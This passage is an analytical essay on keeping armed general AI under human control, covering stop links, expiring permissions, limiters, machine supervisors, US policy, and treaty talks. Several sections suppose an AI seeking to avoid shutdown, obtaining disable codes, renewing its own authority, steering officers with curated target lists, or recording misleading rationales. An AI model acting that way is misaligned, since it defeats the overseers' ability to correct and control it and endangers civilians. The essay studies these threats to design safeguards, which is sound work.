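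General AI may have an advantage when something unexpected happens. In her earlier work, Devitt imagines a child walking into a building after somebody has launched a missile at it. With most weapons in history, the child dies and people call it a terrible accident. A weapon that recognised the child could break off or steer away. A directive can allow this safely by letting the AI use less force than the directive authorises, but never more. A poor judgment would then usually result in a missed target. The rule suits the drone over the fields better than a ship's defences, where holding fire by mistake could kill the crew.

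Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, doubts that machines can make such judgments in ground combat. In 2009 Ramos led an American Ranger platoon in Afghanistan and authorised fire on the wrong location, wounding two Rangers. Every available source, including radio intercepts and snipers with high-power scopes, had pointed to the same conclusion. Ramos thinks autonomous weapons may work in the open ocean or at high altitude, where there is little to confuse them, but not in a street where a crouching child could be playing, hiding or planting a bomb. This is a good reason to limit where such weapons are used, but the incident gives less support to leaving the decision to people, since a well-informed person on the spot got it wrong. Ramos accepts that an AI might have helped by pointing out contradictions in the evidence.

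Long campaigns are the hardest case for advance control. Suppose an AI runs 400 missions a day for a month, each like the one over the fields. It could fire 36,000 missiles without exceeding the limits of any mission, and if 5% of its strikes were wrong, it would make 1,800 wrong strikes. The commander could tell little about the danger of the campaign from the ceiling for one mission, so he or she would also need ceilings for each day and for the whole region.

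People could still do the planning. If studying each square took an officer 20 minutes, 400 squares would take about 133 hours, or one eight-hour day for 17 officers. That is feasible, and unlike reviewers in the middle of an attack, these officers could work at a steady pace. Advance control therefore scales much better than approving every engagement.

An advance directive works less well if the officers depend on the AI for their information. A general AI at headquarters might draw the squares, count the civilians and run the simulations, and so help set its own limits. Devitt argues that a commander given only partial information, chosen to serve somebody's agenda, cannot be morally responsible for the directive. Separate sources for the civilian count would help, and so would short missions with a fresh decision before each one. The single statement of intent that Lacey would give an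 AI for an entire war has neither safeguard. It is an advance directive in form, but nearly everything would depend on how the AI understood it.

### Too vague to build?

Critics of meaningful human control complain that an engineer can't design a weapon to meet it. *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, by Amoroso and Tamburrini, reports that states agree on keeping human responsibility for lethal decisions, but even supporters of meaningful control have not settled what it requires. Their earlier paper, *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* (2019), tried to define it by its purposes, which are to prevent a malfunction from turning into a massacre, to keep somebody accountable, and to leave decisions about life and death to a moral agent. A weapon could serve one purpose and not another. For instance, the drone's three firm limits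 contain a malfunction, but they don't put a moral agent in charge of choosing the target.

Horowitz and Scharre warned that the phrase could become "an empty platitude" that only seems to resolve the problem. CNAS (2015), the American think tank that published their paper, presented the three components to the UN talks but took no position on whether states should adopt the concept. A decade later, Liu and Xu still found no universally accepted definition.

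The American wording is no more precise. The Congressional Research Service quotes a government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term and says no fixed level of human judgment suits every case. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Senate bill would write the requirement for "appropriate" human judgment into law without saying what that judgment would look like.

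The phrase is defensible as a legal standard. The law of war has always used open terms. It forbids attacks that would do "excessive" harm to civilians, and courts ask what a reasonable commander would have done. A single numerical limit could not suit both a ship's gun and an infantry platoon, whereas judges can develop the phrase's meaning from one case to the next. But engineers have to choose settings before there are any cases, so they can't wait for judges to define it.

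Cook, in *Taming Killer Robots*, proposes a test based on time, geography and discernment, which is closer to a specification. Engineers can measure time and geography, and a commander can work out a worst case from them, as with the drone. Engineers can also test discernment on a range, by checking how well a weapon tells a launcher from a lorry. But whoever approves the weapon must still decide how well it has to do so in a town, against an enemy who is trying to fool it.

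## Stop switches, machine supervisors and keeping general AI out of weapons

Equipment must enforce the limits a commander sets before a mission, and people may need to end the mission early if a ceasefire begins or they discover a mistake. Engineers and officers have proposed devices for both purposes, as well as ways to slow general AI down or keep it away from weapons. The proposals are aimed at different steps of the argument about armed general AI, so one that is useless for a ship's interceptors may still work for an AI that plans at headquarters.

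### Stopping a weapon by radio

The most obvious device is a radio link that carries a stop order. The speed premise would be false for any weapon the order reached in time. But the enemy can also send signals to the receiver, either jamming it so that the order never arrives or forging an order to stop a legitimate attack.

Strategic Air Command, which ran the American nuclear missile force during the Cold War, worried about the second danger. Test missiles usually carried explosives that people on the ground could set off if a missile went off course. The command refused to put these explosives on operational missiles because it feared that the Soviets might find a way to destroy all the missiles in flight, according to the writer Eric Schlosser, quoted in Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight*.

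The physicist Frankel (1990), in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, argued that engineers could make forging the destruct command extremely unlikely. Each missile would hold a secret random number, 32 binary digits long, and would destroy itself only if it received the same number. There are about 4.3 billion such numbers, so an enemy with 100 guesses would have one chance in 43 million. A spy might still steal the numbers, so Frankel suggested splitting them between several sites. He also proposed a "disable code" that would switch off the stop link once leaders had irrevocably decided on war, making any stolen number useless.

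The disable code might reassure generals, but it would remove the stop link just when a mistake would do the most damage. It would be even riskier on a weapon run by a general AI, because an AI with a reason to avoid shutdown would also have a reason to obtain the code. People would have to keep the code on equipment that the AI could not reach.

An enemy who cannot break the code may attack the transmitter instead. Chatham House's *The Destabilizing Danger of Cyberattacks on Missile Systems* (2019) warns that missiles depend on information sent to them, even in flight, and that hackers could get into the ground stations that communicate with satellites.

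Even a stop order that arrives may stop too little. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish between stopping one component and stopping the whole process it belongs to. If officers switch off an AI at headquarters after it has sent orders to fifty drones, the drones may still carry out those orders. The officers may also hesitate to switch it off if nobody remembers how to run the battle without it. An army that wants a usable off switch therefore has to practise fighting without the AI.

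### Permission that runs out

An enemy can easily use jamming to stop a drone that halts whenever it loses contact, but nobody can call back one that carries on. The first version of the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, issued in 2012, took a middle course for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed craft. After losing contact, such a weapon could attack a target only if an authorised person had already selected it. The 2023 edition omits the sentence setting this limit, but its definition of semi-autonomous excludes a weapon designed to choose its own targets after losing contact.

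Another design gives the weapon authority to fire that expires unless somebody renews it. Suppose a console sends a drone a signed permission every ten seconds, and each permission lasts one minute. A separate timer on the drone cuts the firing circuit when the latest permission runs out. To stop the drone, the commander stops sending permissions. The enemy has no stop order to forge, and cannot reuse an old permission because each one carries its own expiry time. Jamming still disarms the drone, but not until the last permission it received expires.

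How long a permission should last depends on how bad the interference is and how much damage the weapons could do while it lasts. Suppose interference blocks half of all messages at random, and an AI directs 200 drones that together make 100 attacks a minute.

| Each permission lasts | Chance that every renewal message in that time fails | Attacks possible after the last permission |
|---|---|---|
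| 30 seconds | 12.5% | 50 |
| 1 minute | 1.6% | 100 |
| 2 minutes | 0.02% | 200 |

Extending the permission from one minute to two makes an accidental shutdown far less likely, but doubles the number of attacks that nobody can prevent. If an enemy jams continuously, the longer permission only delays the shutdown.

Expiring authority fails without anyone noticing if renewing it becomes a habit. An operator might click "renew" every minute without looking, or a busy unit might write a program that does it. If the AI controls the console, it could renew its own authority, and the timer would not limit it. The design also assumes that it is safe for a weapon to stop. That is usually true of drones on the attack, but a ship whose interceptors disarm themselves during a missile attack may sink.

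### Coded locks on nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons already have something similar, a coded lock called a permissive action link that keeps a warhead from arming until somebody enters the right code. In later versions, entering too many wrong codes or trying to bypass the lock disables the bomb until a weapons plant rebuilds it. According to the Arms Control Association, American nuclear safeguards in general make it far easier to prevent a launch than to enable one. The same principle would suit weapons run by general AI, since a lost code or a broken circuit would leave them unable to fire.

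The comparison has limits, though. A coded lock controls a single event, and once open, it has no effect on where the weapon goes or what it hits. Nuclear weapons can sit unused for decades, but a drone swarm might need authority for hundreds of attacks in an afternoon, so its operators would want the code within easy reach.

The locks also protect against less than people often suppose. War on the Rocks explains that they keep warheads safe in transit and storage and stop thieves from detonating them. On missiles in silos and submarines, the locks are already open well before any launch, so other safeguards have to prevent an unauthorised launch. Even experts confuse the two kinds of safeguard. According to a well-known story, the secret code for American land-based missiles was once 00000000, but Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, pointed out that the story confuses permissive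 action links with separate "use control systems".

Most importantly, a general AI might try to get the code, which a warhead cannot do. It might find the code on a network or persuade a tired officer to hand it over for the sake of the mission. The lock would therefore have to withstand the weapon itself as well as outsiders.

### Independent limiters

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out while turning an F-16 hard over Arizona, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An instructor flying nearby was shouting a third radio order to recover when an automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses the incident to introduce a general method.

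Runtime assurance splits control of a machine between a complex controller, which may be a person or an AI, and a small program that engineers have checked thoroughly. The controller proposes each action, and the program overrides any that would break fixed limits. Like the firm limits on a mission, this contradicts the first half of the goal premise. Engineers have to verify only the small program, so a cleverer AI does not make the checking harder.

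The small program has to act before the machine reaches a limit. As Hobbs and colleagues explain, a car two feet from a wall has not hit it yet, but at 100 miles an hour it can no longer avoid doing so. Suppose a drone must stay inside a square. If it flies at speed *v* towards the edge, takes time *t* to respond and can brake at rate *a*, it needs a distance of

*vt* + *v*<sup>2</sup>/(2*a*)

At 30 metres per second, with a response time of 0.2 seconds and braking of 5 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is 6 + 90 = 96 metres. At twice the speed it is 372 metres. A bomb cannot brake, so the program has to work out before releasing it whether it could land outside the square.

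Tests of runtime checks on learned controllers are encouraging. In a case study in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021), Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues let neural networks fly groups of F-16s. The networks sometimes gave unsafe commands, but the checks provably prevented collisions. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, a 2026 research agenda, recommends such checks as a complement to testing, because fully verifying realistic learning-enabled systems is not yet feasible.

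These guarantees depend on an accurate model of the machine and its surroundings. An enemy who broadcasts false satellite-navigation signals could make the program compute the wrong position. Many nuclear warheads have sensors that allow arming only after they register the acceleration and free fall of a real missile flight, which software alone can't imitate. An AI's limiter would similarly need its own sensors and power supply, and the AI must be unable to rewrite it. Hobbs and colleagues write that a limiter also adds parts that can fail and openings for hackers, so engineers should leave it out when a simple controller can do the whole job.

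A small program can enforce firm limits on area, time and the number of munitions, but it cannot determine whether a man with raised hands is surrendering or whether the expected civilian deaths are excessive. A program that could recognise a surrender would have to be much more complex, and perhaps as hard to verify as the AI it was supposed to limit.

### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, tried to extend this kind of filter to the law of war. In 2009 he and two colleagues described a prototype "ethical governor" and tested it on a simulated armed drone. The drone's ordinary software proposed an attack on every enemy it identified, and the governor allowed or blocked each one.

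The governor first blocked any attack that violated a list of prohibitions, such as those on firing outside the mission area or near a hospital. It then blocked any attack that the mission's orders did not require. Finally, it searched the available weapons and aiming points for a combination that would probably destroy the target with the least harm to others.

In one scenario the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because it treated the cemetery as a protected cultural site. In another, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a block of flats and a parked taxi. The governor rejected aiming points that would damage either building and chose one that might kill the people in the taxi.

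The prototype shows how a program can apply rules to facts it has been given. Arkin and his colleagues assumed that other software could tell combatants from civilians and estimate how certain the identification was. The governor had an instruction for enemies who had surrendered, but relied on the drone's other systems to detect the surrender.

It handled proportionality with a table. People rated a target's military importance from one to five, and the table gave the amount of civilian harm that each rating allowed. The convoy's rating of two allowed a little. A program can easily check this, but people make the legal judgment when they choose the rating and fill in the table, so the governor only carries out their earlier decisions. The reasons it records would still help investigators. But Communications of the ACM's *Ethical Robots* reported that it was unclear when, if ever, the Pentagon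 would use Arkin's system.

### A second AI as supervisor

A second AI could judge matters that a small program cannot, and do so as fast as the first AI acts. It might compare each proposed target with the commander's orders and block the attack if something seemed wrong. This proposal contradicts the supervision premise.

A machine supervisor helps less the more often it makes the same mistakes as the AI it checks. Suppose the first AI picks a wrong target once in 100 attacks. If the supervisor misses one in ten of those errors, only one attack in 1,000 is wrong. But if the two were trained on similar pictures and use the same camera, a painted decoy that fools the first AI would probably fool the supervisor too. The supervisor might then miss nine in ten errors, and nine attacks in 1,000 would be wrong.

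*Synergistic Simplex* (2026), a proposal for safer autonomous vehicles, notes that copying a learned component does not remove the faults that the copies share. Using different algorithms or different kinds of sensor helps more, so a supervisor that uses radar to check a camera's identification is better than a second program analysing the same picture. The supervisor should also receive the raw data, because a summary written by the first AI could omit the fact that would have triggered an objection.

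People also need a reason to trust the supervisor. A simple supervisor is easier to test but easier to deceive, while the goals of one as capable as the first AI are just as hard to verify. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) proposes checks on changes that AI agents want to make to cloud computing systems. It describes how a gate can strictly enforce an approval procedure, but says that assurance about a change's meaning "remains probabilistic". A military supervisor would have the same weakness when judging whether an attack matched the commander's intent.

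Armed forces can reduce the danger by allowing the machine supervisor only to block attacks. A faulty supervisor could then disarm the force but could not start a strike. But if it wrongly blocks 5% of a ship's forty interceptor launches, two interceptors stay on board, and each may have been the only one aimed at a particular incoming missile.

### Slowing the machine

The speed premise would also be false if engineers made the AI wait. A timer could hold every proposed attack for 30 seconds while a person studied it, and the weapon would fire only if that person approved.

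The cost depends on how soon the target disappears. Suppose missile launchers stay in one place for 20 minutes on average, and are as likely to leave in one minute as in the next. The share that leaves during a delay of *d* minutes is

1 − e<sup>−*d*/20</sup>

A 30-second delay loses about 2.5% of the launchers, and a ten-minute delay loses 39%.

In an example with invented numbers, the AI proposes 100 attacks, 80 on launchers and 20 on milk lorries that it has misidentified. Acting alone, it hits them all. With the 30-second delay, two launchers escape. If reviewers judge 97.5% of the remaining cases correctly, they allow attacks on about 76 launchers and fewer than one milk lorry. Compared with the AI acting alone, the force misses about four launchers and spares almost 20 lorries. The example suggests that few slow targets may escape during a short delay. Hiring enough reviewers is the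 larger burden.

The same delay could be fatal for a ship under attack. If the crew has 27 seconds to launch an interceptor, a 30-second wait would make the launch too late. Requiring a deliberate delay is therefore a good rule for most attacks on the ground, but not for missile defence.

Nuclear policy favors caution in some cases and speed in others. The Arms Control Association quotes the Pentagon as saying that its nuclear alert system "prioritizes surety over speed". But a president who wants the option to launch missiles before incoming warheads destroy them has at most about 20 minutes to decide, according to War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack*. Defenders of this option fear losing the missiles on the ground, and commanders of AI weapons would have the same reason to shorten any delay.

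Armed forces can sometimes gain time by making the first step reversible. Frankel calculated that the ability to destroy missiles in flight would give leaders about 20 extra minutes to check whether an attack was real. He acknowledged the objection that leaders might then launch more readily, as a bluff. The risk is smaller with drones. A commander could send them towards a fixed target at once and have officers examine the evidence during the flight, provided the drones need final permission to strike.

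A delay that exists only in software is easy to remove, and a losing army would be tempted to remove it. And if a reviewer just glances at the picture, clicks "approve" and waits for the timer to run out, the delay gives the enemy 30 more seconds to escape without making anyone safer.

### Separating general AI from weapons

The most direct proposal is to keep general AI out of weapons, which would deny the adoption premise. A general model could still study intelligence and draft plans, but a person would choose the target and give the order, and narrow software would guide the weapon. Liu and Xu favour a rule of this kind. They would let AI act freely on routine tasks, but they class autonomous weapons as high-risk and say that in such cases AI should serve "solely as a support tool" and people should make the final decision.

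Keeping general AI out of weapons would rule out controlling them with vision-language-action models, which Perlo and colleagues thought could bring sharp jumps in what robots can do. A single model of this kind can both interpret an order and carry it out, so there is no natural point for a person to step in. Engineers would have to split the job between two programs, and might lose some of the performance that makes the combined model attractive.

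The split has to be physical to be convincing. If the planning model can send coordinates straight to a launcher, only a software setting prevents it from firing. A stricter design would have no data link between the model and the launcher, so an officer would read the target from one screen and enter it on another. That is slow and risks typing errors, but it limits the number of attacks to what people can enter by hand.

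American policy is less strict. Under the U.S. Department of Defense's directive, a weapon counts as semi-autonomous if an operator selects the target, even if software finds potential targets, shows them to the operator and decides when to fire. Such a weapon does not need the special approval from senior officials that most new autonomous weapons require. A general AI could therefore do nearly all the work of choosing targets without that approval.

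### When the advice sets the choices

Suppose a general AI examines 500 possible targets and shows a colonel three. The colonel compares them carefully and orders an attack on one, but the AI has already discarded the other 497. If the AI's goal were to destroy a particular building, it could list that building beside two obviously worse targets, and the colonel would freely choose it. The AI could also leave out the option of not attacking.

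The barrier is therefore weak against bad advice. Officers can strengthen it by writing down what they want to achieve before they see the list, and by always considering whether to hold fire. They can also have people draw up some lists from scratch, using separate sources. If staff check one list in ten this way and recognise any distortion, they have only a 10% chance of catching a given distorted list. After 20 distorted lists, the chance of having caught at least one is

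1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup> ≈ 88%

Such checks would probably expose an AI that misled its users again and again, but not one that waited for a single important decision.

Keeping a general AI out of weapons is still worthwhile even when its advice determines what officers choose. An AI that only advises can't fire a second after forming a plan, or keep attacking once officers stop giving orders. To turn an army's weapons on people trying to shut it down, it would first have to persuade some officers to fire. It might do that once with a false report about an enemy unit, but a long campaign would require many officers to keep believing it while they received reports of the damage from sources it didn't control.

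## National rules and international agreements

An army can remove the timers, limiters or separate networks it has fitted to its weapons, so whether these safeguards last depends partly on who can make the army keep them. In the United States, the possible checks are the Pentagon's own directive, Congress, and the companies that supply the AI. Internationally, they are a UN instrument that has not yet been written and an understanding between the American and Chinese presidents.

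### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The current US directive, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), binds only the American armed forces. It requires three senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development begins and again before the weapons enter service. The officials must check, among other things, that the design takes account of risks to bystanders and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. Testers must also look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning behaviour that nobody designed, which is a demanding requirement for a general AI.

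The directive doesn't ban any kind of weapon, though the Congressional Research Service notes that news reports often say it does. It also doesn't require a human in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the phrase never appeared in the 2012 version, and it isn't in the 2023 version either. In June 2026, a Pentagon official told NOTUS that, according to the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". That may accurately describe what American forces do, but they could stop without breaking the directive.

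A drone that used an onboard general AI to choose its targets would count as autonomous. It would need both sets of approvals, and it might get them. The deputy defense secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need, although a recent law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about any waiver.

The exemptions in the Pentagon's directive matter more for an AI that reasons faster than its operators. The directive does not cover cyber weapons, and cyberwar is where people are least able to keep up. Weapons that protect ships and bases from sudden attacks do not need the senior review if they target objects rather than people and an operator supervises them. Strictly, a general AI that nobody could stop in time should not count as supervised, even if its operator has a stop button. But the Pentagon judges its own weapons, and it can decide that having the button counts as supervision.

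The directive might not cover a general AI at headquarters, because it exempts autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that officials still picture a drone or a missile when they read the definition, although the software that commands the drones may be what selects the targets. It proposes counting any AI agent that can select and engage targets as an autonomous weapon, whether the agent runs inside a munition or directs a whole force. The paper also calls for the United States to experiment with autonomy sooner, so the broader definition is not meant to slow development.

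Applying the Pentagon's review rules to general AI models would take a lot of work. The Pentagon requires a new senior review of a modified weapon if its algorithms differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. AI companies now release new versions every few months, so the Pentagon would have to hold reviews almost continuously, freeze each model for years, or decide that most updates are too small to count. The third option is the easiest, but it would let a model change a great deal in small steps without a new review.

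### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which directs the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It gives the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires a review every year after that.

It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline. It seems not to have publicly announced a new edition by early December, but one may still exist, because the law requires the defense secretary to notify the defense committees in Congress within 30 days of a change, which can be done without a public announcement. The 2023 text remains the best available guide to American policy.

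The memorandum requires military AI to be "controllable" and "steerable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and take corrective action when needed, but sets no time limit. Officers who discovered a wrong strike the next morning and then adjusted the software would arguably meet this definition. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives. For a general AI, this comes close to requiring that developers give it the right goals, and nobody can yet verify that they have.

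The memorandum also tells agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or significantly change it without the government's approval. The concern is sound, since an enemy might hack a company's remote off switch, or the company might use it in a dispute with the government. But the requirement also prevents the developer, who may be the first to notice that a model is misbehaving, from stopping it.

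Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, objected a week later. In a letter to Defense Secretary Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked whether 90 days was long enough to work out how the changes might endanger American troops. He worried most about friendly fire and harm to civilians in countries that host American bases. Those countries might respond by closing the bases or their airspace, so an enemy would have a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident. He asked how the new directive would guard against these incidents, including any caused by bad targeting recommendations from AI that only advises.

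Gallego wanted answers by 26 June. He had not heard back when he spoke to NOTUS the week after sending the letter. He also argued that taking people out of decisions to kill makes it easier to go to war. Horowitz was less worried about the rewrite because he trusts the armed forces to insist on reliable weapons, but he still thought Congress should put the human role into law. A law would help even if his trust is misplaced, because the Pentagon can rewrite a directive without Congress but cannot change a statute.

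### The Senate's bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee had finished a draft of such a law two days before Gallego wrote. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the committee's text for the 2027 defence bill, which would write the directive's review process into law and require autonomous weapons to allow supervision by human operators. People would have to be able to intervene or end an attack, and the weapons would need a fail-safe that returns them to manual control. The weapons would also have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses in one place.

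The text would forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not forbid AI from helping to choose nuclear targets, a ban that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill.

These rules would cover more than the directive does. According to NOTUS, they would also forbid the armed forces to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", so they would apply to a general AI at headquarters. But they would require only that a weapon allow supervision, not that someone have time to supervise it. A lenient official could say that the swarm complies because its reviewer is able to intervene, even with only 0.6 seconds for each proposal. A minimum time per decision, or a limit on how many weapons one person may supervise, would close that gap. Records of the AI's logic would help investigators, but a general AI might write down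 a plausible reason that had little to do with its choice.

The Senate committee's text largely supports autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technology. It would also give more work to the Pentagon's operational testing office, although the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds. The House committee's version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon. Liang wrote that summer that it was uncertain whether Congress would pass the Senate's rules.

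### Anthropic and the Pentagon

AI companies can also set rules in the terms of sale for their models. These terms bind only the customers who sign them, but they can apply directly to a general model rather than to a kind of weapon.

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) describes the dispute that followed. American forces reportedly used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic asked about the Pentagon's use of its model, and officials began to fear that the company might refuse to allow some operations. The Pentagon then asked AI companies to permit "all lawful purposes". Anthropic was willing to loosen its terms but kept exceptions for mass surveillance of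 Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was about reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that they might be critical for national defence, but that today's leading models were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He did not say that a machine should never make decisions about using weapons, so the company could drop the exception once it thought its models were good enough.

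The government held that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces fight. Acting attorney general Todd Blanche wrote that military authority and operational control belong to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", in a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from a pro-Trump think tank, Thayer (2026) argued more carefully that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but can't become embedded in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations".

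On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk and bar defence contractors from working with it. Anthropic sued in two courts. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures in March. PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle* (2026) reported that an appeals court in Washington refused to do the same in April. The two cases seem to have been separate, since both continued, although the Congressional Research Service took the Washington ruling to undo the California order. On 27 August the California judge ruled for Anthropic and set the designation aside. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), observers expected the government to appeal, and Anthropic was still fighting in Washington against a second designation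 made under a different law.

A developer knows better than any general how often its model fails, and it can reasonably refuse to sell the model for a job the model can't do. But the public did not elect Anthropic, and a contract is a weak safeguard because the Pentagon can buy from another company. NSPM-11 makes this easier by calling for models from several suppliers and for agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. If Anthropic won in court, the government could not punish a company for its terms, but nobody else would have to adopt them.

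The exception would also not address much of the argument about armed AI. The Congressional Research Service wrote in April that the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using any leading AI model inside an autonomous weapon. The war in Iran had shown how much a model could contribute to targeting without being inside such a weapon.

### The conference in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. At their review conference of 16 to 21 November 2026, they were supposed to decide whether to start negotiating binding rules.

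A majority of states wanted to negotiate a binding instrument. Jurist reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort, and that campaigners counted 98 states that supported negotiations or were open to them. These governments argued that the existing laws of war were written without automated targeting in mind.

Russia held that existing law already governs such weapons. It also raised procedural objections and cited its earlier paper arguing that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The United States preferred voluntary norms, such as its declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which 58 states had endorsed by late 2024. The Congressional Research Service gives some of the reasoning behind American policy. In a 2018 paper, the government argued that automated targeting can hit military targets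 more accurately and with less danger to civilians. Officials have also said that the United States may have to build these weapons if its competitors do.

The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) shows how the proposal shrank over the week. Løvold favours a treaty, but the changes in wording are clear regardless of that view.

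| When | What the draft proposed |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument by consensus, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
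| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of prohibitions, and its chief delegate reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. A group of government experts will work on the text in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding.

The Swiss ambassador who presided called this a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross said it regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. The Red Cross's view is more convincing, because any draft the experts produce may be useful but will bind nobody, and either Russia or the United States can veto a binding version.

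Løvold concludes that states that want a treaty will have to pursue it outside the convention. Supporters of the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines did this. Russia, China and the United States never joined that treaty, and in 2025 five members that border Russia gave notice that they would leave. A treaty on autonomous weapons might similarly restrain the states least likely to build the most dangerous ones, though it could also make such weapons less respectable and harder to export.

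How far any law or agreement would apply to a fast general AI depends on how it defines the weapons it covers. If the experts keep the wording they adopted in September, an officer could still take a weapon outside the rules with a two-second click. The rules would be much harder to avoid if the text also stated what the officer must know and how much time the officer must have.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

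The American and Chinese governments have said less than the diplomats in Geneva, but their forces matter most. At a meeting in Peru in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their public accounts of the meeting.

That statement is fairly clear but narrow, because it covers a single decision that only a few people in each country can make. It isn't a treaty, and it doesn't mention the warning systems and advisers those people rely on. A president who ordered a launch because a general AI had misread radar data would still have complied with it.

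Trump and Xi agreed when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026 that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. Bessent added that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, quotes these remarks from his television interview of 20 November.

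Bessent did not define any of the important words. If "super intelligence" means all AI, the agreement covers the software in a Phalanx gun, but if it means machines far more intelligent than people, the agreement covers nothing either army is known to have. "Major" could refer to an invasion or to a single strike on a warship. "Involved" could mean that a person studies the evidence for an hour or just presses a key.

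His account also changed as he went on, from "any military decisions" to "major military actions", and finally to saying that no major operation should be *launched* without human involvement. The last version would permit nearly everything people fear from armed general AI. A president could approve a war and leave every attack after that to the machine, much as Lacey proposes.

The Reuters story quotes neither a joint text nor a Chinese official, so it doesn't show whether Beijing would describe the agreement the same way. Bessent said that competition over AI would continue and that American companies needed to keep their lead. Still, the understanding is useful because it gives officials on both sides a reason to ask each other what "involved" means, and Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

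### Checking that people are still in control

Even a precise agreement would be hard to check. Inspectors can count missiles and measure their range, but whether a drone waits for an operator may depend only on its owner's policy, according to Just Security. An army could comply for years and then remove the operator from 10,000 drones with one software update just before a war.

Outsiders can't easily check compliance even within one country. After the 2023 revision, Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had been through the senior review (DefenseScoop, *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023). Congress has since required a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, but a rival government would want better evidence.

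In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), Gubrud and Altmann proposed that each weapon keep a protected record of every engagement, including what the operator saw and did. The army would keep the record secret but send a treaty organisation a hash of it, which is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing the file changes the code, and nobody can work out the file from the code. If a strike later looked suspicious, inspectors could ask for the record and use the hash to check that the army had not altered it.

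Such records could catch routine cheating. Suppose an army bypasses its operators in 1% of attacks, and inspectors examine 300 records chosen at random. The chance that they find at least one violation is

1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 95%

The times in the records would also show inspectors whether officers were approving targets too fast to check them, such as one every two seconds. But a hash proves only that nobody has changed a record since the army sent the hash. The record could have been false from the start, and an attack that the army never recorded would have no hash. Inspectors would have to compare the records with strikes they knew about from satellite pictures or wreckage.

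Records also show only what an army has already done, so its peacetime records would not reveal a plan to remove its operators on the first day of the next war.

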